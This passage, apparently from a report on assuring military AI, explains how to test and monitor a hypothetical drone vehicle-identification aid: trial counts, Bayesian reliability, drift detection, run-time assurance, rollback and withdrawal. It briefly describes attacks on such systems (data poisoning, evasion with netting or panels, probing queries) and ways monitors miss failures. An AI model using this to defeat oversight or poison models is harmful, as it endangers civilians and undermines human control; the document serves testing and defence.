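Withholding the data matters even if the developers are honest. Suppose they train 20 versions of the vehicle aid, all with a true false-positive rate of 2%, and test each on the same 1,000 civilian vehicles. On average a version will wrongly mark 20 of them, but the best score will probably be about 12, just by chance. If the developers choose that version and report its score, they will be claiming a rate of 1.2% for an aid that is no better than the rest. Testing it on a new set of vehicles would probably give a rate closer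 to 2%.

An independent test set also becomes less reliable as developers learn what is in it. If testers tell the developers exactly which trucks the aid got wrong, and the developers fix those cases, the next score on the same trucks will overstate how well the aid handles new ones. The manual suggests enlarging the set over time, which helps if the new footage stays secret too.

### The model, the system and the team

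Testers may examine the model by itself, but they must test it as part of the whole system. The manual warns that training on the same data twice can produce two different models, so a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. It doesn't cover a version that engineers have compressed to fit on a drone's small computer. If the vehicle aid passed on a server, testers need to test the compressed version too.

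Tests of the whole system can reveal faults unrelated to classification. The camera might send frames too slowly, or the map might show a mark 50 metres from the truck. Testers must also evaluate the possible consequences of errors, since a mark in the wrong place is harmless on an empty road but not beside a school.

Tests of the human-machine team cover workload, the quality of the instructions, and whether users can predict what the system will do. Testers must check that users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it, including when the system is operating outside the conditions in which it normally performs well. With the vehicle aid, for example, the analysts would have to realise that a dust storm had made the marks less reliable.

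The test strategy must also include a plan for monitoring the system for changes in its design or environment that may require new tests. The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger these tests.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a small change in an image can change a model's answer, so testers struggle to generalise from the cases they tried. It also advises them to check that a project's requirements are testable. A requirement that an aid "identify vehicles reliably" would become testable if it set a measurable limit, such as wrongly marking no more than 2% of civilian vehicles in desert daylight.

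In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends surrogate platforms, which let a team try its autonomy software on a cheap drone, for example, before risking an expensive one. The companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later release.

### How many trials are enough?

Neither the manual nor the arithmetic of testing tells an official what error rate to accept. The arithmetic does tell testers how many trials they need to show that a system meets a given rate. Suppose the aid wrongly marks a civilian vehicle with probability $p$. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets $n$ civilian vehicles right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can reject a rate $p$ with 95% confidence if a clean run that long would happen no more than 5% of the time:

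$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 150 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 2%. Testers can also allow some failures in exchange for a longer test:

| Error rate to show, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with up to five failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 105 |
| 2% | 150 | 526 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 105,000 |
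| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10.5 million |

The bottom row corresponds to "Improbable" in the Pentagon's risk matrix. No programme is likely to film and label three million vehicles for one test.

The shorter test is cheaper but rejects many good systems. An aid with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of identifying all 150 vehicles correctly. It has a 57% chance of passing the longer test, which allows up to five mistakes in 526. An aid with a true error rate of exactly 2% would pass either test only about one time in 20, so developers who want to prove that an aid meets the 2% limit have to build one with a considerably lower error rate.

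Testers also have to count civilian and military vehicles separately, because the false-positive rate is measured on civilian vehicles and recall on military ones. Showing a recall of at least 90% with up to five misses takes 105 military vehicles. In random footage from the aid's first district, where 5% of vehicles are military, testers would have to label about 2,100 vehicles to find that many. In the second district, where the share is 1%, they would have to label about 10,500.

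The analyst's catch rate is harder still to test. To show that analysts catch at least 90% of false marks, testers need about 105 false marks. The aid produces only 190 in every 10,000 vehicles, so they would have to run it on about 5,500 vehicles. Planting false marks on random civilian vehicles would save time, but those would probably be too easy to catch. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that programs written by separate teams for the same task tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Likewise, a dusty farm truck that fools the aid may well fool the analyst, so testers should use the aid's real mistakes.

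A system can also pass by chance if the programme repeats the test enough times. Suppose the aid fails on its 120th vehicle, the developers retrain it, and the testers start again from zero. If retraining leaves the true failure rate at 2%, each new attempt at 150 clean trials has about a 5% chance of success. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 39%, and the final report might mention only the clean run. The manual partly addresses this by requiring test plans to state when and how often developers train the model, including during test events.

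### What can earlier evidence add?

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have years of experience with its predecessor or a record of careful development. An assessor can use such evidence through Bayesian statistics, by stating a belief as probabilities before the test and then updating them with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence failure-free testing can give an assessor with very little prior knowledge of a system. After the system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the assessor should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. If the goal is an even chance of lasting a million hours, and the budget covers only 1,000 hours of testing, the assessor must essentially believe before the test begins that the system meets that goal.

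Fixing faults as they appear makes a system more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, it had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. The total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. The gains shrink because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and because any repair can introduce a new fault.

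A supplier's good record is limited evidence that its next product will be reliable. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and the assessor knows nothing else, the estimated chance that the next one will do so is 11 in 12. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity between software products. A vision model for forests might make quite different mistakes from one for deserts, even if both use the same code.

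Another difficulty is that a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible error rate, which no assessor can justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

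Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, set out the basic version. Let $b$ be the failure rate that the assessor must show, $\varepsilon$ a stricter target that the engineers aimed for, and $\theta$ the assessor's confidence before testing that they hit it. After $n$ clean, independent trials, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than $b$ is at least

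$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The pessimism lies in where the formula puts the probabilities. It treats a good system as only just good enough to meet the stricter target, and a bad one as only just worse than $b$, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. With a required rate of 1 in 10,000 and a stricter target of 1 in 100,000, the formula gives these results:

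| Confidence before testing that the system meets the stricter target | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing needs little more than a quarter of the 30,000 trials required under the simple rule, while one who is 50% confident needs more than 30,000. At 95%, the test is unnecessary because the assessor has assumed the conclusion. Whether fewer trials are enough therefore depends on where the starting figure comes from. It is hard to see how anybody could justify 90% for a new vision model in an unfamiliar country.

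Cautious assumptions can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered an assessor who wants 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely at the start, 4,602 failure-free trials are enough. If the assessor commits to only a rough outline of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. A single failure raises the two totals to 9,229 and 52,320. With some other outlines, no number of later successes is enough after one failure.

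Records that mix different kinds of error can also be misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. They found that, even under cautious assumptions, a log recording only total failures could make the monitor look more reliable than a log separating the two kinds would.

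One false alarm illustrates the reason. A sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never give false alarms and that its rare failures would all be missed dangers. The false alarm is then very strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one, and the assessor's confidence falls to zero. It can recover only if the assessor has grounds to believe that even good monitors sometimes raise false alarms. The sceptic cannot make this argument when the log records only "one failure". For the vehicle aid, testers should at least record whether each error was a civilian vehicle marked as military or a military vehicle missed.

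### Trials that differ from use

All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use and that they are independent. Both assumptions can fail badly.

Suppose the aid wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles in clear air and 11% in dust. If a tenth of the test footage is dusty, its overall error rate is 2%, and with enough trials the testers will measure that correctly. In a season when 60% of the footage is dusty, the rate will be 7%, even though the aid hasn't changed, because the 2% applies only to the mixture of weather in the test. If the testers had reported the two rates separately, the unit could have worked out the 7% itself.

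New targets are a worse problem because the testers have no error rate to report for them. If a local militia starts using a model of pickup truck that never appeared in the footage, the 150 clean trials do not show how the aid will label the same kind of truck when a farmer drives it.

An experimental American target-recognition programme performed much worse when its sensor data changed, according to remarks by Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson that Defense One reported in December 2021. The software first worked with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time. Its confidence score was 90%, so a user who relied on that score would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

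Independence fails most often because one vehicle appears in many images. If a test uses 3,000 frames of civilian trucks and the aid makes no false marks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the false-mark rate. But if the frames show only 30 different trucks, and the aid tends to get a truck right in every frame or in none, the test effectively has 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. Testers should count trucks instead of frames, and perhaps count filming days too, because trucks filmed on the same afternoon share the same light.

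Failures also cluster during use. Salako and Zhao explain that a system can enter conditions it handles badly and stay in them for a while, or that one failure can leave the software in a corrupted state that leads to others. A drone flying along a smoky valley could mislabel a dozen vehicles in a row after weeks without an error. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

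The manual calls for testers to define what makes a test adequate. It suggests measuring how different the test data are from the training data, and how well the combinations of features in the test data match those in the field. These measures help find gaps, such as a complete lack of dusk footage, but they can't include a feature that nobody thought to record.

### Looking for failures on purpose

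Random sampling is the right way to estimate an error rate, but it finds rare faults slowly, so testers also deliberately choose difficult cases.

One method the manual names is combinatorial testing, which systematically covers the ways conditions can interact. Suppose the vehicle aid must handle five types of vehicle, four kinds of terrain, three weather conditions, three camera angles and two times of day. There are 360 combinations, and 150 clean trials in each would take 54,000 vehicles. But many faults need only two conditions to coincide, such as dust and a low camera angle. Testers can cover every pair with about 20 well-chosen tests, because each test includes ten pairs. Covering every set of three conditions takes at least 60 tests.

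This works very well for ordinary software, which usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur. A vision model may fail only some of the time under the same conditions. If the aid wrongly marks 20% of civilian trucks in dust at a low angle, a test with one image has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Testers need 14 images of different trucks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The results also don't give an overall error rate, since the tests include rare combinations as often as common ones.

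In adversarial testing, people try to defeat the system. The manual requires it as part of testing whether a system can survive enemy action, and lists several kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the model's training or test data. In evasion, the attacker changes what the system's sensors detect, perhaps with netting or painted panels. An attacker might also query the system to learn how it responds or to extract information from it. A separate manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), partly covers attacks on the surrounding computers.

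For the vehicle aid, a test team would try to hide military trucks and to make civilian vehicles look military. An enemy could gain from the second tactic as well as the first, because a force that bombs a disguised bus has killed civilians and wasted a weapon.

The rule of three does not work against an enemy who can learn. If 150 disguises fail to fool the aid, testers cannot conclude that fewer than 2% of future disguises will succeed, because the enemy does not pick disguises at random. Once one works, the enemy can put it on every truck, and the aid's recall on those trucks might suddenly drop from 90% to almost nothing. An official can learn from an adversarial test how much skill, time and access the test team needed to fool the aid. An attack that two people developed in an afternoon is a much more urgent problem than one that took a laboratory six months and required a stolen copy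 of the model.

### What simulation can and can't replace

Some conditions are too rare or dangerous to stage. The manual allows testers to combine real equipment with simulated environments, and to use simulation to explore how a system fails. Testers could use a simulator to present the vehicle aid with thousands of trucks in sandstorms, or to fly an autonomous drone towards a simulated crowd.

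Testers must validate the simulator too, which means checking that it represents the real system and its surroundings well enough for the purpose. The manual refers them to a companion, DoD Manual 5000.102, for the procedure. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also insists that testers combine digital models with live data to validate and update the models.

How well a simulator matches reality limits what it can prove. Suppose the aid handles 30,000 simulated civilian vehicles without a false mark. In the simulator, its error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. To check the simulator, the testers then film 300 real civilian vehicles, recreate each scene on the computer, and find no case in which the aid succeeded in simulation but failed in reality. By the rule of three, such hidden failures could still occur in up to 1% of scenes. The real error rate can be no more than the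 simulated rate plus the rate of hidden failures:

$$0.01\% + 1\% = 1.01\%$$

300 clean trials on real vehicles would have shown at least as much without a simulator. To prove a rate of 1 in 10,000 this way, testers would need around 30,000 live comparisons, or some strong reason other than testing to trust the simulator.

Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving that there are none. If the aid keeps marking buses as troop carriers in simulation when the sun is low, testers can film a real bus at sunset to check whether it makes the same mistake, which may take only an afternoon. A fault confirmed this way is real even if the simulator is crude, and developers can start work on it before any unit receives the aid.

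## How can operators check a system that is in use?

A unit that receives the hypothetical vehicle aid relies on the assumptions behind its risk rating. The unit can check some of them, such as the software version, in seconds. Checking the error rate takes much longer because someone has to find out what the vehicles actually were.

A run-time monitor is a separate check that watches a system in use and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when something crosses a limit. One possible set of monitors for the aid looks like this, with invented limits:

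| Assumption | What the unit measures | Who sees the result | What triggers action | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same version and configuration | A digital fingerprint of the model and its settings | System administrator | Any mismatch | The camera changes but the software doesn't |
| Same operating domain | Position, time, camera angle and visibility | Drone crew and analyst | Any value outside the approved range | Nobody listed the condition that matters |
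| Same kind of input | Image statistics, compared with the test footage | Supporting engineers | A gap too large to be chance | Only a small, dangerous group of vehicles changes |
| Same error rates | The aid's marks, compared with the true identity of sampled vehicles | Engineers and commander | A sequential test reaches its upper limit | The identities arrive late or are wrong |
| Safeguards in use | Share of marks an analyst reviewed, and time spent on each | Analysts' supervisor and commander | Any unreviewed mark, or review times half those in the tests | An analyst approves marks without looking |

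Designers have to plan for these checks before the system is fielded. The Department of Defense notes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that detecting drift may require recording a model's inputs and outputs in ways that no single mission needs. If the aid discards the images of vehicles it did not mark, nobody can check them later.

### Version, domain and safeguards

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one number in the model changes the string. The fingerprint should cover the settings as well as the model. One setting is the threshold score above which the aid marks a vehicle, and lowering it would raise both recall and the false-positive rate without changing the model.

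Operators also have to check every model inside a larger product, such as Claude within the Maven Smart System, because the product's version number may not identify the model that produced a particular answer. A substantive change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system, also calls for a check, and the Ministry of Defence requires teams to show that performance is still satisfactory afterwards.

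The ministry requires monitoring of the operating domain at a "contextually appropriate rate". For the aid, that rate would differ by condition. The software should check the drone's position continuously, because a drone can fly from desert into farmland within minutes, but the season needs checking only occasionally. The weak point is that the list of conditions may be incomplete. A monitor that compares time, place and camera angle with the approved range will not raise an alarm about smoke from burning fields if smoke is not on the list.

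The ministry requires teams to demonstrate that a system behaves safely on inputs from outside its domain. For the aid, a simple way to do this is to hide the marks while the drone is outside the domain. A warning light is a poor response if an analyst can ignore it and keep using the marks.

Safeguards need to be monitored separately because they can lapse while the software works perfectly. Suppose three analysts can each review 220 marks in a shift, which is enough for the 640 marks that the aid produces from 10,000 vehicles. If traffic doubles, there will be 1,280 marks, and either about half will go unreviewed or each review will get shorter. The supervisor can see either problem in the software's records, but can't tell from them whether an analyst who reviewed a mark would have caught a mistake.

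### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that can degrade performance. Dust, for example, changes the input images. If a militia starts using ordinary white pickups, the images may look the same as last month's, but the right answer for some of them has changed. A monitor that examines only images cannot detect this second kind of drift.

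For the first kind, a common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two sets of numbers. Engineers choose something to measure in each image, such as the contrast between the vehicle and the road. They take 2,000 images from the original test footage and 200 from today's flight. For each contrast value $x$ they work out the share of images at or below it, $F_{\text{test}}(x)$ in the old footage and $F_{\text{today}}(x)$ in the new. The result of the test is the widest gap between the two:

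$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{test}}(x) - F_{\text{today}}(x) \right|$$

Chance alone always produces some gap, but if nothing has changed, the gap between samples of $n$ and $m$ images will exceed about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$ only 5% of the time. For 2,000 and 200 images, this limit is about 0.10. If 20% of the test images fell below a certain contrast and dust has raised that share to 50% in use, the gap is at least 0.30 and the monitor raises an alarm.

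Suppose the air is clear, but 5% of the civilian vehicles are a type of farm truck new to the aid, and the aid marks them all as military. The false-positive rate rises from 2% to about 7%. The other images look as they did before, so the new trucks cannot by themselves create a gap of more than about 0.05, half the limit. The monitor will usually raise no alarm, even though the aid makes more than three times as many false marks. A larger daily sample would help only if the new trucks also differ in contrast.

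Detectors also raise alarms when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared the KS test with four other detectors on census income data, in simulations of 30 days of monitoring. One of the four, the population stability index, sorts values into ten bins and compares the share in each. With no drift and 50 samples a day, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 samples it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 on none. Small samples are noisy, and at 50 a day chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm limit of 0.2.

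The KS test did best overall. It gave false alarms on an average of less than one day in 30, and it detected the artificial drift, a shift in people's ages, on up to 90% of days when the shift was large. A detector called maximum mean discrepancy almost never detected the drift, but a unit that judged detectors only by false alarms might well have bought it, because it gave just as few as the KS test.

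Checking many measurements at once makes false alarms more common. If engineers ran 14 independent KS tests a day at the 5% level, they would get at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes each test less sensitive. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results give identical counts with and without it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the correction, although the arithmetic behind it is sound. The experiment also used census records, which are very different from drone video, so a unit would need to repeat the comparison on its own footage.

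Even a real shift may be harmless. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, distinguishes monitors that track errors from monitors that track the data. Only the first kind needs the right answers, but the second may flag changes that don't affect performance. If farmers harvest their crops and the fields turn from green to brown, the image statistics will change a lot, even if the aid works just as well. After a few such alarms, engineers may start to ignore the monitor.

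Some newer methods try to react only to damaging shifts. One approach tracks how often models that performed equally well in training disagree about new data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor called D3M, with a proof that it resists raising an alarm when a shift does not worsen performance. This would spare the engineers the harvest alarm. But without the right answers, no method can detect a change in what the images mean if the images themselves stay the same, as with the militia's pickups.

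### Spotting a single unfamiliar object

The KS test is applied to a batch of images, whereas out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify a single object that is unlike those in the training data. The model's own confidence is a poor guide. In one American target-recognition programme, the software reported 90% confidence but was right only about a quarter of the time.

A second model can provide a partly independent check. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), an object detector labels an object, for example as a chair. Another model, SAM3, then searches the same image for chairs. If SAM3 finds no chair where the detector labeled one, the method flags the object as unfamiliar.

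In one published failure, the method rejected an ordinary chair because the second model did not find it. In another, the detector had labelled two objects in the scene as potted plants. A third apparent failure, involving a clearly visible bottle, was probably caused by errors in the dataset's labels.

Engineers have to choose how readily such a method flags objects. A standard setting accepts 95% of familiar objects and flags the other 5%. Out of 10,000 familiar vehicles, that would be 500 needless warnings, nearly as many as the aid's 640 marks. If a farmer's pickup closely resembles a militia's, both models may classify it as military, so the most dangerous mistake may produce no warning.

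### Why checking the marks is not enough

Analysts already look at the vehicles the aid has marked. Operators can use their findings to measure the aid's precision, the share of marked vehicles that are military, but not how many military vehicles it misses. In the first district, a perfect check of all 640 marks would show that 450 were military, a precision of 70%. A second aid with half the recall and half the false-positive rate would correctly mark 225 vehicles and wrongly mark 95. Its precision would also be 70%, but it would miss 275 military vehicles instead of 50.

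The military vehicles the aid missed are all among those it did not mark, so the unit has to check a random sample of unmarked vehicles too. In the first district, 9,360 vehicles are unmarked, of which 50 are military. A sample of 300 would contain between one and two missed targets on average, and about one sample in five would contain none. If recall fell to 60%, the average would rise to about six. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a serious loss of recall but not a slight one.

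The false-positive rate also depends on unmarked vehicles, because they include most of the civilian ones. Where targets are rare, a unit can estimate the rate closely by assuming that every unmarked vehicle is civilian. Near a front line, that estimate could be badly wrong. If half of 10,000 vehicles were military and the aid found only 60% of the military ones, the assumption would make a true rate of 2% appear to be 1.4%. The Department of Defense similarly notes that precision and recall both ignore the harmless objects a model correctly left unmarked, and can mislead when those objects matter to the mission.

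The sample should come from the raw video rather than the aid's list of vehicles, because that list leaves out any vehicle the software failed to recognise, such as a truck under netting.

### What a force learns after a strike

Ground truth is what an object really was, established independently of the system's output. It is scarce in combat because the force may not control the place it has bombed, and the explosion may have destroyed the evidence. Ordinary damage assessment mainly establishes whether the strike destroyed its target, so it can record a success even when the system mistook a bus for a military target.

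Checking is harder when strikes happen quickly. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI-assisted targeting could outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The warning concerned checks on targets, but investigators have the same problem after a strike. A team that can examine five strike sites a week will cover most of the strikes in a slow campaign, but that share falls to almost none as the pace increases.

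The sites they do examine are a biased sample, because strike records leave out the false marks that the analyst caught and every vehicle the aid failed to mark. Even if the force attacked every mark that survived review and correctly identified every wreck, it would find 450 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones. About 4% of the strikes would have been mistakes, compared with 30% of the aid's original marks. Strike records therefore measure how well the whole team performed on the vehicles it chose to attack.

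Correct strikes are also easier to confirm than mistakes. A truck full of ammunition may explode again after the bomb hits, which is good evidence that it was military. A farmer's truck burns without a second explosion, but so does an empty army truck, so the fire doesn't show which one was hit. If assessors count only clear cases, they will confirm many correct strikes and leave the mistakes under "unknown".

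Checkpoints, patrols and sharper images from another sensor can identify vehicles that nobody attacked, but these sources have their own biases. Soldiers at a checkpoint, for example, mostly see daytime traffic on main roads. If the aid wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles on paved roads and 8% on dirt tracks, and a third of the traffic uses the tracks, its overall error rate for civilian vehicles is 4%, but data from checkpoints on paved roads would show 2%. The unit can reduce the bias by choosing random moments in the drone video and, where it is safe enough, sending a patrol or another aircraft to identify whatever was there.

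### A sequential test of the error rate

Suppose the unit has a supply of vehicles it knows are civilian and wants to learn quickly whether the false-positive rate is still 2% or has risen to 5%. It can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The checker updates a score after every vehicle and stops once the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the sample size in advance.

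A false mark is 2.5 times as likely at a rate of 5% as at a rate of 2%. A correctly unmarked vehicle is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.95/0.98. Taking logarithms lets the checker add instead of multiply:

$$\text{false mark: } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} = +0.916 \qquad \text{correct: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.98} = -0.031$$

The score starts at zero. If the unit accepts a 5% chance of error each way, the limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or $\pm 2.94$. At the upper limit it concludes that the rate has risen to 5%, and at the lower limit that the rate is still 2%. Between them it keeps checking. In terms of vehicles, the rule works like this:

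| Civilian vehicles checked so far | Conclude 2% if false marks number | Conclude 5% if false marks number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Too early | 5 or more |
| 100 | 0 | 7 or more |
| 200 | 3 or fewer | 10 or more |
| 300 | 6 or fewer | 13 or more |

If the true rate is 5%, each vehicle adds an average of $0.05 \times 0.916 - 0.95 \times 0.031$, or about 0.0163 points, to the score. The test ends at the upper limit 95% of the time and at the lower limit 5% of the time, so the average final score is $0.9 \times 2.94 = 2.65$. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0163 gives an average test length of about 163 vehicles. If the true rate is 2%, the score falls by about 0.0121 points per vehicle, and the average length is about 218 vehicles. The real averages are somewhat higher, because a false mark usually takes the score a little past the limit.

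A test with a fixed sample and the same error chances would need around 400 vehicles. The sequential test's advantage is even greater when the aid fails badly. In the dusty conditions where the aid wrongly marks 11% of civilian vehicles, the score reaches the upper limit after about 40 vehicles on average. The test is slowest when the true rate is about 3.3%, where it takes around 300 vehicles and is equally likely to reach either conclusion. The commander should therefore decide beforehand whether a rate of 3.3% is acceptable.

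The vehicles also have to be independent of one another, because four false marks in a row take the score from zero past the upper limit, and a single convoy driving through dust could produce all four.

### Late and wrong ground truth

Suppose a checkpoint establishes the status of ten civilian vehicles a day that the drone has also filmed. If the aid's false-positive rate has risen to 5%, the test will take about 16 days to detect the rise. If the records take another two weeks to reach the engineers, the alarm will come after a month. By then, an aid that checks 1,000 civilian vehicles a day will have made about 900 more false marks than the assessment allowed for. If analysts still catch 90% of these, they will have missed about 90.

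Good results from before a change can also delay the alarm. If the score had fallen to −2.5 when the dust season began, it would have to climb 5.44 points to trigger the alarm, which takes about 330 vehicles at a rate of 5%. Operators can reset the score to zero whenever it drops below zero, so that old successes cannot offset new failures. This version never reaches a lower limit, so it runs indefinitely and will eventually raise a false alarm on a good aid. Raising the upper limit makes false alarms rarer, but real problems then take longer to detect.

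Wrong identifications by the checkers who establish ground truth do more damage than late ones. Suppose the checkers can see the aid's marks and agree with half of those that wrongly label a civilian vehicle as military. They record those vehicles as military, which removes the errors from the civilian sample. A true error rate of 5% then looks like 2.6%, and the aid passes the test about 82% of the time instead of 5%. The checkers should therefore identify the vehicles before they see any marks.

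Mistakes in the other direction cause false alarms. If the checkers record one in five military vehicles as civilian, the aid's correct marks on those vehicles will look like errors. In the first district, a true rate of 2% then looks like 2.9%. The test raises a false alarm about 32% of the time, and the unit may withdraw a sound aid. Checking more vehicles won't fix either problem. Having a second person independently identify some of the same vehicles would at least show how often the checkers disagree.

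### A simpler controller that takes over

In run-time assurance, a monitor watches a complex controller, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when the system reaches a limit. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense suggests that the monitor check whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output.

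Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration with a neural network that taxis an aircraft. Engineers at Collins Aerospace gave the network a simulated defect, and the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded part of the work. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that engineers should verify the architecture around a network because the network may still behave unexpectedly.

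NASA researchers have tested similar methods in flight on uncrewed aircraft (Ancel, 2024). Their safety functions assess risk during the flight and run independently of the autopilot, which has not been assured. If necessary, the aircraft carries out a contingency plan automatically or the pilot intervenes.

Collision avoidance shows why a separate monitor is worth having. Cofer (2023) reports a mathematical analysis of a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an approaching one at the minimum distance. A monitor that tracks the distance between the aircraft can catch this without insight into the network, because a sensor can measure that distance.

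Handing control back to a human can also be dangerous. The Department of Defense describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft with a neural-network controller after the mandatory safety reviews but before its flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included inadequate protection against leaving the safe flight envelope and a possibly unsafe manoeuvre for returning control to a human.

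It is harder to set a limit on targeting because the limit depends on the same classification the system has to make. On a taxiway, the limit can be the edge of the pavement. The corresponding limit for an armed drone would be "do not attack civilian vehicles". A monitor that could reliably recognise civilian vehicles would be a better classifier than the one it was supervising, so the force should use it as the main classifier.

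Engineers can still limit the circumstances in which a system can attack. The Ministry of Defence requires measures to constrain a system's behaviour, and says these may be geospatial, temporal or functional. A simple, verified program could stop a drone from attacking outside a marked area, after a set time or within 500 metres of a listed hospital. These limits reduce the number of civilians at risk, but they do not protect a farmer who drives through the permitted area at the permitted time.

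The fallback may itself be unsafe. Holding fire protects the farmer, but it may be the wrong choice for a gun defending a ship against missiles, so the ministry asks teams to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". For the vehicle aid, the obvious fallback is to hide the marks and let analysts search the video themselves, but they would then have to look at 10,000 vehicles instead of 640. The unit should try this fallback before it has to rely on it.

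### Retesting, rolling back and withdrawing

The operational testing manual requires American programmes to identify measures that will need re-evaluation because of new sensors, new data feeds or a changing threat. For the vehicle aid, sensible triggers for re-evaluation would include a new camera, a new district, an unfamiliar type of vehicle and an alarm from the sequential test. The loss of experienced analysts should also trigger re-evaluation, even if the software stays the same.

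In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense also favours regularly testing fielded systems with difficult scenarios and teams that try to make them fail, because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. The tests cost money and can disrupt operations, so a busy unit will be tempted to postpone them. But they can uncover problems that no monitor was designed to detect.

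A retrained model needs tests of its old abilities as well as its new ones. Training on woodland footage might improve the aid's performance in woodland but worsen it in the desert, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires both kinds of test after an update.

If an update causes a problem, going back to the earlier version is often the quickest fix. The Department of Defense requires test organisations to support this kind of rollback, as well as automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system. To roll back, the unit needs to have kept the old model, its settings and its test results, and to know that the old model still works with the current cameras.

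Rolling back solves only problems that came with the update. If dust is the cause, the earlier version may do just as badly. Rolling back may also bring back a flaw that the update had fixed. Suppose version 4 of the aid can recognise a militia's new truck but wrongly marks more buses than version 3 did. Returning to version 3 would reduce the errors on buses, but the aid would miss the new trucks. A commander has to make that choice and needs to know both error rates to do so.

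British rules are stricter when no acceptable version is available, because JSP 936 requires that any system outside acceptable bounds be withdrawn pending review. The Ministry of Defence applies this to ethical as well as technical failures, and wants any halt to be carried out safely. The American guidebook on AI-enabled systems instead calls for evaluations that help officials decide whether a fielded system's performance still justifies its use. The British rule is better for a system that helps to choose targets, because whoever wants to keep using the system must justify doing so.

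The rule works only if somebody has defined the bounds. The ministry requires clear performance targets for the operating context, but JSP 936 leaves the numbers to each project. If a project wrote only that "the false-positive rate must stay acceptable", a commander under pressure could easily justify keeping the aid running. The project could instead write that the aid comes out of use when the sequential test reaches its upper limit, and name the officer who will review it. With the limits used here, about one test in 20 would lead the unit to withdraw an aid whose false-positive rate was still 2%. The unit would have to accept that, and have enough analysts to work without the aid during the review.

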